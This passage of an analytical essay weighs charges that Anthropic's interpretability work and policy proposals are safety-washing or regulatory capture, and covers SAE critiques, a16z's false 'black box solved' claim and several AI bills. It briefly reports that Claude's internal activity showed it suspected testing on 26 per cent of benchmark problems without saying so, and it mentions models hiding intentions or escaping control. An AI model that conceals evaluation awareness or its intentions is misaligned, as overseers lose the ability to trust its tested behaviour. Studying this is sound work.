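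One reader asked why the steering experiments didn't count as practical, since Templeton and colleagues had made Claude write a scam email by turning up a feature. Casper replied that the team had chosen its edits after seeing which features looked clear. He wanted researchers to start from a fixed list of edits and then test whether an SAE could make them. He added that the team hadn't compared its edits with those from any of the many other methods for changing a model's behaviour, though he admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult because an SAE takes so much computing power to train.

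Another reader pointed out that an alarm based on a feature could miss relevant text. Developers would like such an alarm to sound whenever a feature that represents something dangerous becomes strongly active. But he found text plainly about the risk of uncontrollable AI that hardly activated the feature Anthropic had given that label. He picked the examples by hand, so they don't show how often this happens, but the paper didn't measure that either.

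The Manifold question asked whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items within a year, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It closed as a "no" in June 2025. That rules out only very fast progress, because a "yes" needed at least five of the seven harder items, and the person who set the question presumed that this hadn't happened and waited for objections.

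### What Anthropic told specialists and what it told everyone else

Casper also named sentences in the paper that he thought claimed too much. One was "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models." Another called the features "highly abstract: multilingual, multimodal, and generalizing between concrete and abstract references". He also objected to the statement that eight months earlier SAEs had recovered features with a single meaning from a small one-layer model.

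He called these motte-and-bailey claims, meaning that readers take away a bold claim but the writer can retreat to a modest one if challenged. The sentence about interpretable features, for example, is true if it means that an SAE finds some features that people can name. But a reader could easily take it to mean that the features in general make sense. The team hadn't established this, since most of the features in its largest SAE were dead and it had no rigorous way to check the rest.

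Casper also criticized the publicity. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't take part in peer review, which would normally catch such sentences. He complained that each new paper brought many posts from the company and its staff, all saying that they had made groundbreaking progress and that the model was even more interpretable than they had thought, though work remained. It also seemed to him that Anthropic had arranged for a New York Times article to appear on the day of the paper, although he granted that the article discussed limitations helpfully. He was "beginning to be concerned" that the company's recent approach "might be better explained by safety washing than practical safety work". But he also wrote that SAE research was not entirely misguided and might well turn up useful clues.

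But there is good evidence that the researchers weren't trying to persuade their colleagues that the work was nearly finished. Chris Olah, who leads this research at Anthropic, told the New York Times that lots of other challenges lay ahead, and the paper had a section on the team's inability to evaluate its features. Two months later, Olah published "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), describing the main problems still open.

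But those notes were for specialists, and the team asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. A general reader was more likely to see Amodei's 2025 essay, in which he cited 30 million features without mentioning the dead ones. He wrote that recent progress made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He also conceded that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value", so he wasn't hiding the problem, but the caveats become less detailed as the audience grows.

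*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post from 2026, makes the same complaint about a newer method. Natural language autoencoders turn a model's internal activity into a paragraph of English and then back into activity. Using this method, Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Claude's answers did not reveal how often it suspected this. The blogger thought that the method worked well enough to use, but that the press release left out three structural problems acknowledged in the paper.

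The overselling charge has some merit, though it is stronger against Anthropic's publicity than against its papers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on Casper's review, seems to have it about right. He thought that other people systematically overrated the Anthropic team's work and that the team could do something to prevent it. He also argued that exaggeration is worse in this field than in most because one of the field's main aims is to detect subtle and dangerous failures.

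Amodei's main message, that nobody understands these models and that this is dangerous, is harder for critics to explain. A company that only wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to say so. Critics can reply that the reassurance comes from the promise that Anthropic is close to fixing the problem, and the "verge of cracking" line fits that reading. But that promise falls well short of claiming that the problem has gone.

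### Who told governments that the problem was solved

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told both the US president and the UK Parliament that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. To Casper, the way Anthropic presented its research seemed to have led to this claim. He also blamed it for a viral post that said researchers would solve interpretability and safe models would follow.

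Cody Rushing, a commenter, thought this was unfair because Anthropic's team had always been clear that interpretability was far from solved. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, agreed. He thought the right conclusion was that "a16z are making bald faced lies to major governments", and that hype from Anthropic had nothing to do with it. Casper accepted most of this but still wanted to know where people in government got such misconceptions. He expected that sentences like the one about interpretable features contributed.

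Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, repeated the claim to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he argued against restrictions on open-source AI, partly on the ground that thousands of people can inspect open code for flaws. He wrote that supporters of safety rules often point to the black box, but that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem", which he said ensured the integrity of open-source models.

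Casado cited no research and didn't mention Anthropic. The Claude 3 Sonnet paper cannot have misled him, since it appeared five months later. The result on a one-layer model that Anthropic announced in October 2023 is a possible source, but even complete success on such a tiny model would not be evidence about the open-source models he wanted to protect. He also had his own reason to make the claim, because if nobody could see inside AI models, that was an argument for the rules he opposed.

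Later events make honest confusion less likely. Casado acknowledged under questioning that the statement was untrue, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page partly written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the version sent to the president, said he "hadn't proofread" it and that it was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. The page reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. It also quotes Nanda as saying that the claim was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation".

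Nanda's argument about blame is stronger. Casper's question takes for granted that a16z held a mistaken belief, but the evidence suggests that at least some of the people behind the statement hadn't thought about whether it was true. Casper's worry makes more sense when applied to the audience. Senators who have read about exciting progress in interpretability are less likely to notice that a claim like Casado's is absurd. Another commenter suggested that researchers should therefore write with hostile readers in mind, but admitted that this would be annoying and might not be worth the effort.

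### Credit for the company and recruits for the race

Even research that nobody exaggerates can help a company scale. If the public and the safety community see Anthropic as the responsible developer, it will more easily hire, raise money and keep regulators friendly. Interpretability suits this purpose well because its results are attractive and easy to show, and young researchers like the field. A forum moderator who praised Casper's review called interpretability one of the most accessible and popular routes into technical safety work.

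Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had worried about that popularity in a 2023 post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He started from Nanda's list of theories of impact, which are accounts of how research would make the world safer, and argued that most of them failed. He thought that auditing a model for deception with these tools was out of reach, that other work could guard against deception more easily, and that interpretability might do harm by giving people a false sense of control. If he was right, every talented newcomer who chose interpretability could have done more useful work elsewhere, even if the field described its results honestly.

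His argument is about the whole field, including academics who have nothing to gain from scaling. To turn it into a charge against Anthropic, a critic has to add that the company benefits from the false sense of control. People who discussed Amodei's 2025 essay online did add this. One wrote that Anthropic was more damaging than OpenAI because it was the most effective company at giving people who fear extinction a reason to sell out and keep quiet. Another guessed that Anthropic did 75 units of harm per dollar, compared with 100 for an average AI company. The same person saw a substantial chance that Anthropic was the worst of all, because its greater but still inadequate attention to safety might reassure people enough to stop good regulation. These are guesses, as the participants said, but they show how someone can believe both that Anthropic is safer than its rivals and that it makes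 the world more dangerous.

Later in 2025, a critic called Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" in an online essay. The critic argued that they had sped up AI twice, first by scaling the GPT models at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor that promised to put safety first. According to the essay, the safety community trusted that promise, with prominent figures encouraging engineers to apply and wealthy sympathisers investing. The critic gave Anthropic's technical safety research almost no weight, judging none of it groundbreaking enough to make up for the acceleration.

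This last step is the weakest in the essay, because its writer also believes that nobody can control artificial general intelligence well enough to make it safe, and that perhaps nobody ever will. Someone who believes that would give no weight to interpretability research whatever it found. The argument about acceleration may still be right, but it isn't evidence that the research is poor.

An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied in the comments. The employee thought many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and disagreed with its author on basic questions, such as whether any of Anthropic's published work on safety and interpretability mattered, and whether a company can help make AI safe by succeeding commercially. The employee had written down conditions for leaving, including if the company misled the public about its Responsible Scaling Policy, and said they would have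 quit and spoken out years earlier if the essay were right. They didn't have time to write a detailed rebuttal, and they relied partly on information they couldn't share.

The statement is believable as sincere, and it counts against the idea that Anthropic's staff privately regard their safety work as a show. It doesn't address the complaint about recruitment. If Anthropic's reputation attracts people who sincerely care about safety, its offices will be full of them whether or not their presence makes the world safer.

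Another commenter replied directly that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work at the frontier, the companies will carry on with people who worry less. The commenter thought this effect would outweigh any slowdown from the missing workers, and found it strange that so many people assumed the reverse. The argument is serious, but it works only if worried employees change what a company does. If they mostly make the company more productive and better liked, the critics are right about them.

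It is unclear how much of the attraction comes from interpretability in particular. Amodei's essay doubles as a job advertisement: he says neuroscientists especially should consider the field and mentions openings on Anthropic's own team. But he also asks academics and independent researchers to do the work where they are, and tells competitors to spend more on it, which would be odd if he mainly wanted the best people and the credit for himself.

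### Research that is also a product

Amodei says openly that he hopes interpretability will give Anthropic a "unique advantage" commercially. Elsewhere in the essay he describes a market among banks and operators of safety-critical systems, which avoid AI models because nobody can set firm limits on the models' mistakes. He says better interpretability could help set those limits. He also writes that AI models predict DNA and protein sequences well but people struggle to understand the patterns behind the predictions, and he cites recent papers in which interpretability helped.

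He lists these obstacles in finance and biology under the heading "The Dangers of Ignorance", next to deception and biological weapons. But a bank that can't use Claude to assess mortgages is a lost sale for Anthropic, which is hard to call a danger. Critics who think the company relabels commercial work as safety work could cite this as a strong example.

One critic in the online discussion of the essay objected more sharply. Amodei treats interpretability as an aid to prosaic alignment, which means making AI systems safe when developers build them with roughly today's methods. The critic thought this plainly wouldn't work for the systems companies intend to build, because the companies are training agents to pursue goals and will run into the known failures of such training. The critic also said that interpretability gives its owner an advantage in capabilities, and that Amodei pretends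 it is simply a safety measure, as if safety and capabilities didn't conflict in a race. Another participant agreed that the companies were foolish to rely on prosaic alignment alone, but wasn't convinced that it "clearly" fails.

"Pretends" is too strong, because Amodei announces his commercial plan to his competitors, but he doesn't discuss the conflict. He treats the commercial value as a bonus that will tempt other companies into research that is good for everyone. This could work, since safety features help carmakers sell cars.

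Whether it works depends on what customers want to buy. A bank needs to explain a decision well enough to satisfy a regulator. The scan Amodei wants has to catch a model that is hiding something, perhaps from the people who trained it. Some tools may serve both purposes, but a company that follows customer demand will work on explaining ordinary behaviour and will have less reason to study models that resist inspection. Neither Amodei nor his critics says how Anthropic divides its effort between the two.

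Casper came to see this as the larger issue. In a later post, he sometimes wondered whether he should have worried less about mechanistic interpretability failing and more about it succeeding. He expected the tools to favour defenders, because using them to remove an ability from a model should be easier than using them to add one. But he had little confidence that companies would use them only for good, and he thought outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they did, because companies reveal so little and because of safety-washing. He concluded that the whole field would have been a waste for safety unless the tools reduced risk more than they advanced capabilities.

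### A statistical test, and why it doesn't fit

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues proposed a way to detect one kind of safety-washing with data. *Safetywashing* examines benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies report scores for their models. If more capable models always score higher on a safety benchmark, a company that announces a higher score has only built a more capable model and is presenting that as progress on safety.

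The test has three steps. The researchers first collect the scores of many models on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and put these on a common scale. They then combine them into one capability score for each model, with the weights that capture as much as possible of the variation between models (statisticians call this the first principal component):

capability of model i = w₁·z₁(i) + w₂·z₂(i) + … + wₘ·zₘ(i)

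Here each z is the model's score on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. Finally, they rank the models by capability and by the safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the rankings agree. A correlation near 1 means that the safety benchmark adds almost no information beyond the capability score. Many well-known safety benchmarks had high correlations, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, but others did not.

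The test is currently of little use for assessing interpretability, because it needs a score for each of many models, and interpretability researchers usually report how well one tool worked on one model. For example, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, but for Claude 3.5 Haiku alone. Applying the test would require running the same tool on a long series of models, from weak to strong, and measuring its success on each.

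Measuring how interpretability success correlates with capability would be worth doing, but the result would need careful interpretation. Success might rise with capability simply because researchers use AI models to label features, and better models write better labels. It might equally fall, since Amodei says that larger models are more complicated. A strong negative correlation would remove the suspicion that interpretability merely tracks capability, but it would be terrible news, because the tools would be getting worse just as people came to need them.

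The test also could not settle the complaint about relabelled products. It measures whether a safety score goes up when models become more capable. The complaint is that interpretability is capabilities research presented as safety work, and checking whether the research makes models more capable would require tracing what developers did with the findings.

### Telling safety-washing from honest failure

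Weak results can't show whether a team is sincere or its employer only wants good publicity, because a sincere team working on a very hard problem will also have mostly partial successes. Even writers whom nobody suspects of wanting to make AI companies look good support funding the work. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, by Yudkowsky and others, guesses that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be, but still favors spending a billion dollars on it.

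Whether a team exposes its work to failure is more revealing. Casper asked Anthropic to compare SAEs with other methods, a test that SAEs might fail. Google DeepMind's team later ran such comparisons and gave SAEs a lower priority after simpler methods did better. A company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to publish that result. Anthropic could take a similar risk with its loosely worded goal for 2027 by stating in advance which problems it will plant in which models, how many its tools must find, and how many false alarms it will accept. Outsiders could then tell whether it had met the goal.

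Publicity is easier to check. Anyone can compare a press release with the paper it announces and list the limitations it omits, as the blogger did in 2026. A single omission could be due to carelessness or lack of space. But carelessness is a poor explanation if the same kind of limitation is missing year after year, even after critics have pointed it out. It would count in Anthropic's favour if it corrected outsiders who exaggerate its results, as Nanda did when a16z exaggerated the field's.

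The complaint that safety research wins Anthropic credit and recruits doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so evidence of sincerity doesn't answer it. A critic would need evidence of whether, without Anthropic's famous safety research, its engineers would have gone to a rival or to a university, and whether legislators would have written stricter rules. Nobody in these disputes offers any. People who turned the company down or left it would be better witnesses on this than those who stayed.

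## The charge of regulatory positioning

If warnings about AI influence legislators, it matters which laws the company giving the warnings wants. Amodei took three positions on policy in his April 2025 essay. He gave a public reason for each, and each could also help Anthropic:

| Position in April 2025 | Amodei's reason | How Anthropic could gain |
|---|---|---|
| No law yet that makes companies scan their models | The technique is too immature for anyone to know what the law should ask for | It stays free to decide what a worrying scan means for a release |
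| A duty to disclose safety practices | Companies learn from each other, and the public sees who behaves responsibly | It already publishes such documents, so most of the new cost falls on others |
| Export controls on chips to China | Democracies could spend part of their lead on interpretability | Chinese competitors get fewer chips |

Amodei's opposition to mandatory interpretability scans fits the charge worst. A company that wanted to use the law against its rivals would ask for a requirement that it could meet more easily than they could. Interpretability was the obvious candidate, since Amodei thought OpenAI and Google DeepMind should put more resources into it. He may have had a selfish reason to oppose a mandate, because it would bind Anthropic too, but he wasn't trying to handicap competitors.

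The charge fits disclosure rules better. In June 2025 Amodei called for a national disclosure standard in the New York Times. He wrote that Anthropic already released such information, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. But he also wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies, so Anthropic's closest rivals would have had to do little more to comply. He wanted a law because companies might become less willing to disclose as their models grew more powerful.

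Export controls help every American frontier developer by holding back Chinese ones, so they give Anthropic no obvious advantage over OpenAI. Amodei said in an October 2026 public statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted on thezvi, that supporting the controls had caused problems with industry partners on whom Anthropic is "very dependent". Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI has stopped supporting the controls, which would be strange if they had no downside for American developers.

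### The accusation that Anthropic uses fear to capture the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials that should restrain it. Opponents of AI regulation accuse Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people.

The most persistent of these critics is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's "AI czar". Freedom Bunker's admiring *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him from a May 2025 podcast. He said that uncontrollable superintelligence and widespread job losses were legitimate worries, but that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence, and he suspected "an agenda". In October he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on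 Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

A month later the accusation appeared in a draft executive order for President Trump, which Transformer published in full in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption*. The draft blamed state AI laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". It also gave Sacks a role in deciding whether a federal disclosure standard should replace those laws.

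Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had made a related complaint about Amodei in Paris in June 2025: "he believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". He added that Amodei thought AI was too expensive for anyone else to build. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang was answering a question about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, so he wasn't discussing a particular law. Anthropic replied that Huang was putting words into Amodei's mouth, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*. Anthropic's reply seems right, at least about the April essay, which asks for no limit on who may build AI. LeCun made a more specific accusation that November, about restrictions on open-source models.

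All three men had interests of their own. Nvidia sells the chips that export controls keep out of China, LeCun's employer at the time published open-weight models, and Sacks comes from venture capital. Neither these interests nor Anthropic's revenue settles whether Amodei or his critics are right.

Anthropic's first answer to Sacks was weak. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that in many areas the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration. But a company can agree with a government on many issues and still use fear to get the laws it wants. Sacks's claim about startups is more useful than the insults, because anyone can check whether the laws Anthropic supported apply to startups.

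### Karpf's objection to oversight that the industry designs

Some critics want more regulation of AI companies but don't want Anthropic to design it. After Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing, Karpf wrote that its three proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that Amodei would revise them whenever they got in the company's way. He argued that Amodei has consistently asked for rules that give Anthropic an advantage over the rest of the industry, such as requiring every company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

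Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but expects commercial ambition to warp his good intentions. Evidence that the warnings are sincere would therefore weaken Sacks's argument but not Karpf's. Karpf would rather rely on public authorities, and cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could enforce existing rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm. He also objects to Amodei's comparison between evaluators inside AI companies and the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires it, and Karpf thinks that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill would end up like Enron's auditors.

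Karpf is wrong to write that Amodei thinks we should trust the AI industry to regulate itself, because three months earlier Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models. Karpf's prediction that Anthropic would revise its proposals to suit itself is more plausible. People could test it within weeks, when a bill Anthropic had been showing to legislators leaked.

The leak also gave safety advocates evidence for their own charge, that Anthropic weakens the rules it claims to want. They and Sacks are unlikely to both be right about the same rule, because a rule too weak to restrain a large developer probably wouldn't crush a small one it doesn't cover. But Anthropic has supported different rules at different times, so each group may be right about some of them.

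### SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have put binding safety duties on developers of the largest models, including Anthropic. In a public letter, Amodei asked for changes to the bill, including weaker enforcement before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of the changes, he wrote a second public letter saying that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

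In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalled having mixed feelings about SB 1047. He feared that legislators would write a fixed list of requirements before anyone knew what the risks would look like. He wrote that Anthropic had made this mistake with its own RSP, and that such a list could easily lead a company to devote 95 per cent of its compliance effort to things that matter very little while missing some of the biggest risks. The worry is reasonable, though it also suits Anthropic's interests. SB 1047 as first written would have cost both Anthropic and its rivals money, and the changes Anthropic wanted would have made compliance cheaper for all of them. A company trying to burden its competitors would have been more enthusiastic about the original bill.

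In June 2025 Amodei argued in the New York Times against a proposal by Republicans in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban would have freed Anthropic from state regulation, and every large AI company stood to save money from it. Amodei argued that without a federal plan, the ban would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy.

SB 53, which California passed later that year, was much closer to what he had asked for. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025), the bill would require the biggest AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it. The company pointed out that it already published its RSP and detailed model reports, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft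 did something similar, but "now all covered models will be legally held to this standard". It warned that without the law, companies might have growing incentives to cut back their safety work and disclosures.

The endorsement also praised the bill for exempting startups and smaller companies. This weakens Sacks's claim, made only weeks later. Startups could still suffer indirectly, for instance if dozens of states passed conflicting laws, but he didn't make that argument in his post.

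Complying with SB 53 therefore cost Anthropic little, and its main rivals not much more. Supporting the bill did Anthropic more harm politically than financially. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that this support had been "politically perilous", and Sacks's attack suggests that he wasn't exaggerating. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

But the law did less to hold Anthropic to its promises than the endorsement implied. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its RSP, and that the framework contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on thezvi, that Anthropic will write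 one document for the law and another "for real". If a company can do that, a disclosure law can't stop it from abandoning the stricter document.

Anthropic later supported disclosure laws in New York and Illinois. In September 2026 it backed a Massachusetts bill alongside AI safety groups, while OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported. Anthropic therefore seems more likely to want such laws than to be using them as cover.

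### The June 2026 call for a power to block models

In the June essay, Amodei wrote that disclosure was no longer enough. He had asked for it first because nobody could yet say what form the risks would take, and disclosure would produce the evidence for better laws. He wrote that the risks had now arrived, above all in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown what such models could do. He compared AI models to aircraft, which a government agency can ground until they pass its tests.

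His proposal would have qualified outsiders test the largest models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Anthropic released a detailed version, the Advanced AI Framework. It would cover only companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta as meeting these thresholds. Penalties would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

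This proposal would burden Anthropic as well as its rivals, because the government could block a release on which Anthropic had spent heavily. Amodei says that people attacked the company intensely for suggesting it. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios predicted critics would say that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing.

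In August, Sacks said officials would make every model wait in line for approval, like drivers at the Department of Motor Vehicles, and called the idea "a DMV for AI". He thought the delays would hand victory to China and the system would become "pure regulatory capture". The first complaint is about the harm regulation could do, and it could well be right. But Anthropic's models would face the same delays, so delay alone doesn't show capture. Sacks would also need to explain why the delays would hurt other developers more than Anthropic.

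His side has a better argument than the one he gave. Suppose testing and audits cost every covered company $20 million a year. That is 4 per cent of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, but only about 0.04 per cent for Anthropic at its May 2026 run rate of $47 billion. The thresholds spare a startup these costs only until it becomes a serious competitor. Penalties that rise with revenue don't remove this problem, since a company pays for tests whether or not it breaks the rules.

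LeCun's worry also has some basis. Amodei wanted officials to be able to reverse a release as well as block it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model's weights once people have downloaded them. A careful regulator would therefore have to be stricter with open-weight models before release. None of Anthropic's proposals bans them, but a company that sells access to closed models would find it easier to comply with this rule than a company that gives its weights away.

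### The draft bill that leaked in October

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a bill of its own. Six weeks later Amodei published five principles for legislation. With the June framework, that makes three versions of a federal law in six months:

| | June framework | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping a model | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, from one of three causes | Unacceptable risk to society, or safeguards too weak for the model's capabilities |
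| What the government could stop | Release | Release and internal use | Release, internal use and training |
| Who would evaluate | A government agency, or private bodies that it authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | A government agency or bodies that it authorises, plus evaluators inside each company |
| State law | Stays unless Congress matches or exceeds the framework | Gives way on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Free to go further in most areas |

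The October draft listed three causes, which were a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model escaping its developer's control. It no longer included automated AI research. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and that the bill barred every other federal department, agency and officer from doing so. Developers would pay their own evaluators, but the payment couldn't depend on the result.

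*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, on thezvi, collects reactions to the draft, including Calvin's. He wrote that he was "viscerally angry" at several points as he read it. He objected to the combination of two parts. One would take away much of what states can do, apparently including their power to suspend a model that threatens their citizens with an imminent catastrophe. The other would make the remaining federal power very hard to use. The head of the agency would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to that explanation. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but would not be instructed to consider the harm from leaving the model running. Calvin concluded that people would be less protected against catastrophes than under existing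 law.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling Anthropic's bill "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and more than any other frontier developer had offered. He liked its provisions on keeping auditors in place and giving them information. But he found it weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. Anthropic's bill gave the government almost no power to write further rules, although Anthropic had said when it endorsed SB 53 that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology advanced. Bullock also thought it "kind of wild" that evaluators would need no government licence, since lenient evaluators would win the most customers.

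Anthropic backed away from its own position most clearly on state law. In June it had held that state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's framework (Quartz, 2026). Alex Bores, a New York politician, pointed out that the October bill was weaker than the framework. By Anthropic's own standard, the bill shouldn't have overridden any state law.

The numbers in the bill are easier to defend. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion come from California law, and a bipartisan House draft used the same ones in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The House draft used them to define the risks that companies must plan for and report on, while Anthropic's bill used them to determine when the government may intervene and also required the danger to be imminent. That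 standard is much harder to meet. In 2025 Amodei was most worried about a model that hides its intentions, and it would be very difficult to prove to a judge that such a model is about to cause a catastrophe.

The draft would have put testing and reporting costs on Anthropic and its rivals, and spared all of them some state laws and the risk of a quick shutdown. Anthropic had particular reason to want protection from a shutdown. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February. In June, two days after *Policy on the AI Exponential* made the news, Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of American export controls. Access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026)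 criticized the bill for leaving regulation to a "comparatively friendly" federal government, but that description hardly fits the government's treatment of Anthropic.

People who agree on these facts disagree about Anthropic's motive. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against it than that the government will be unable to enforce rules against anyone, and that its policy team put business interests ahead of safety. Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might also want to limit powers a hostile president could abuse. Anthropic could have had both motives. Whatever the motive, the draft supports the safety advocates' charge much better than Sacks's, because Anthropic was asking for weaker restraints on all frontier developers, including itself.

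### How Anthropic defended the draft

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics a few days after the leak in a statement that appears on thezvi with Mowshowitz's replies. He said the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in legal language, and that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic would like to see become law. Mowshowitz replied that people who circulate a bill show what they would settle for, and that a bill this weak was a bad sign even as a first offer.

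Cimino said that any override of state law should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and should come only with a strong federal standard. He promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He also defended the override on political grounds, saying that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a bill that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. This is a fair point about bargaining, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic conceded this in its own draft, before anyone had publicly offered it something in exchange.

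Mowshowitz defended the blocking power by arguing that courts should guard against abuse, and that they can already act quickly on urgent dangers in workplaces or from chemicals. He agreed that the standard mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He pointed out that under workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary order without notifying the employer. He thinks a government facing irreversible harm should be able to stop a model first and argue the case afterwards.

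Cimino also said that the bill wouldn't replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. That seems to conflict with the reported clause forbidding every other department to suspend a model. Which reading is correct matters because export controls took Anthropic's models offline in June.

He was more willing to give ground on the thresholds, saying it was probably time to reconsider them. He also listed Anthropic's additions since the summer's incidents, which would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model and require companies to report a model that broke out of containment and got into outside systems. Mowshowitz called the court's power over internal use a big improvement.

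In a separate reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that Anthropic had made some mistakes and, according to Mowshowitz, agreed that it could have handled the draft bill better. But he argued that Calvin was mostly criticizing Anthropic's basic strategy, the race to the top, and he responded with a list of choices that had lost the company money or political goodwill. Apart from SB 53, the June proposal and export controls, most of that list concerns how Anthropic runs its business, and it can't show that this bill was a good one.

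### The five principles of November

The November principles reversed the most criticised parts of the draft. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a full account of them:

1. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or outsiders that it authorises, would test and audit models, and officials could stop their release, training or internal use.
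3. Independent evaluators would have access much like an employee's.
4. Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and officials could extend the wait.
5. A model above a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, or officials could stop its training or deployment.

Amodei now wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed every regulation. That brought him closer to Karpf, who wants liability to be used more. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

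These principles would burden Anthropic and its rivals more than anything it had proposed before. The burden that is easiest to measure is the waiting period, which by law would last four to six times as long as the 14-day voluntary version Anthropic is trying out. That would matter considerably to a company that says Claude already leads 26 per cent of its AI development work. But the rule would restrict research, not sales, so Anthropic could presumably keep earning money from a model during the wait. If every frontier developer waited equally long, their order in the race would stay much the same, which would benefit whoever is ahead. A follower would gain if its weaker models fell outside the rule, and so would a Chinese company that ignored it.

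Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei about state law and liability but doubted that the first two principles would change much. The major developers already test their models, and he saw no way to write a duty to report risks that a determined company couldn't game. He gave Anthropic's separate compliance document for SB 53 as one reason for his doubts.

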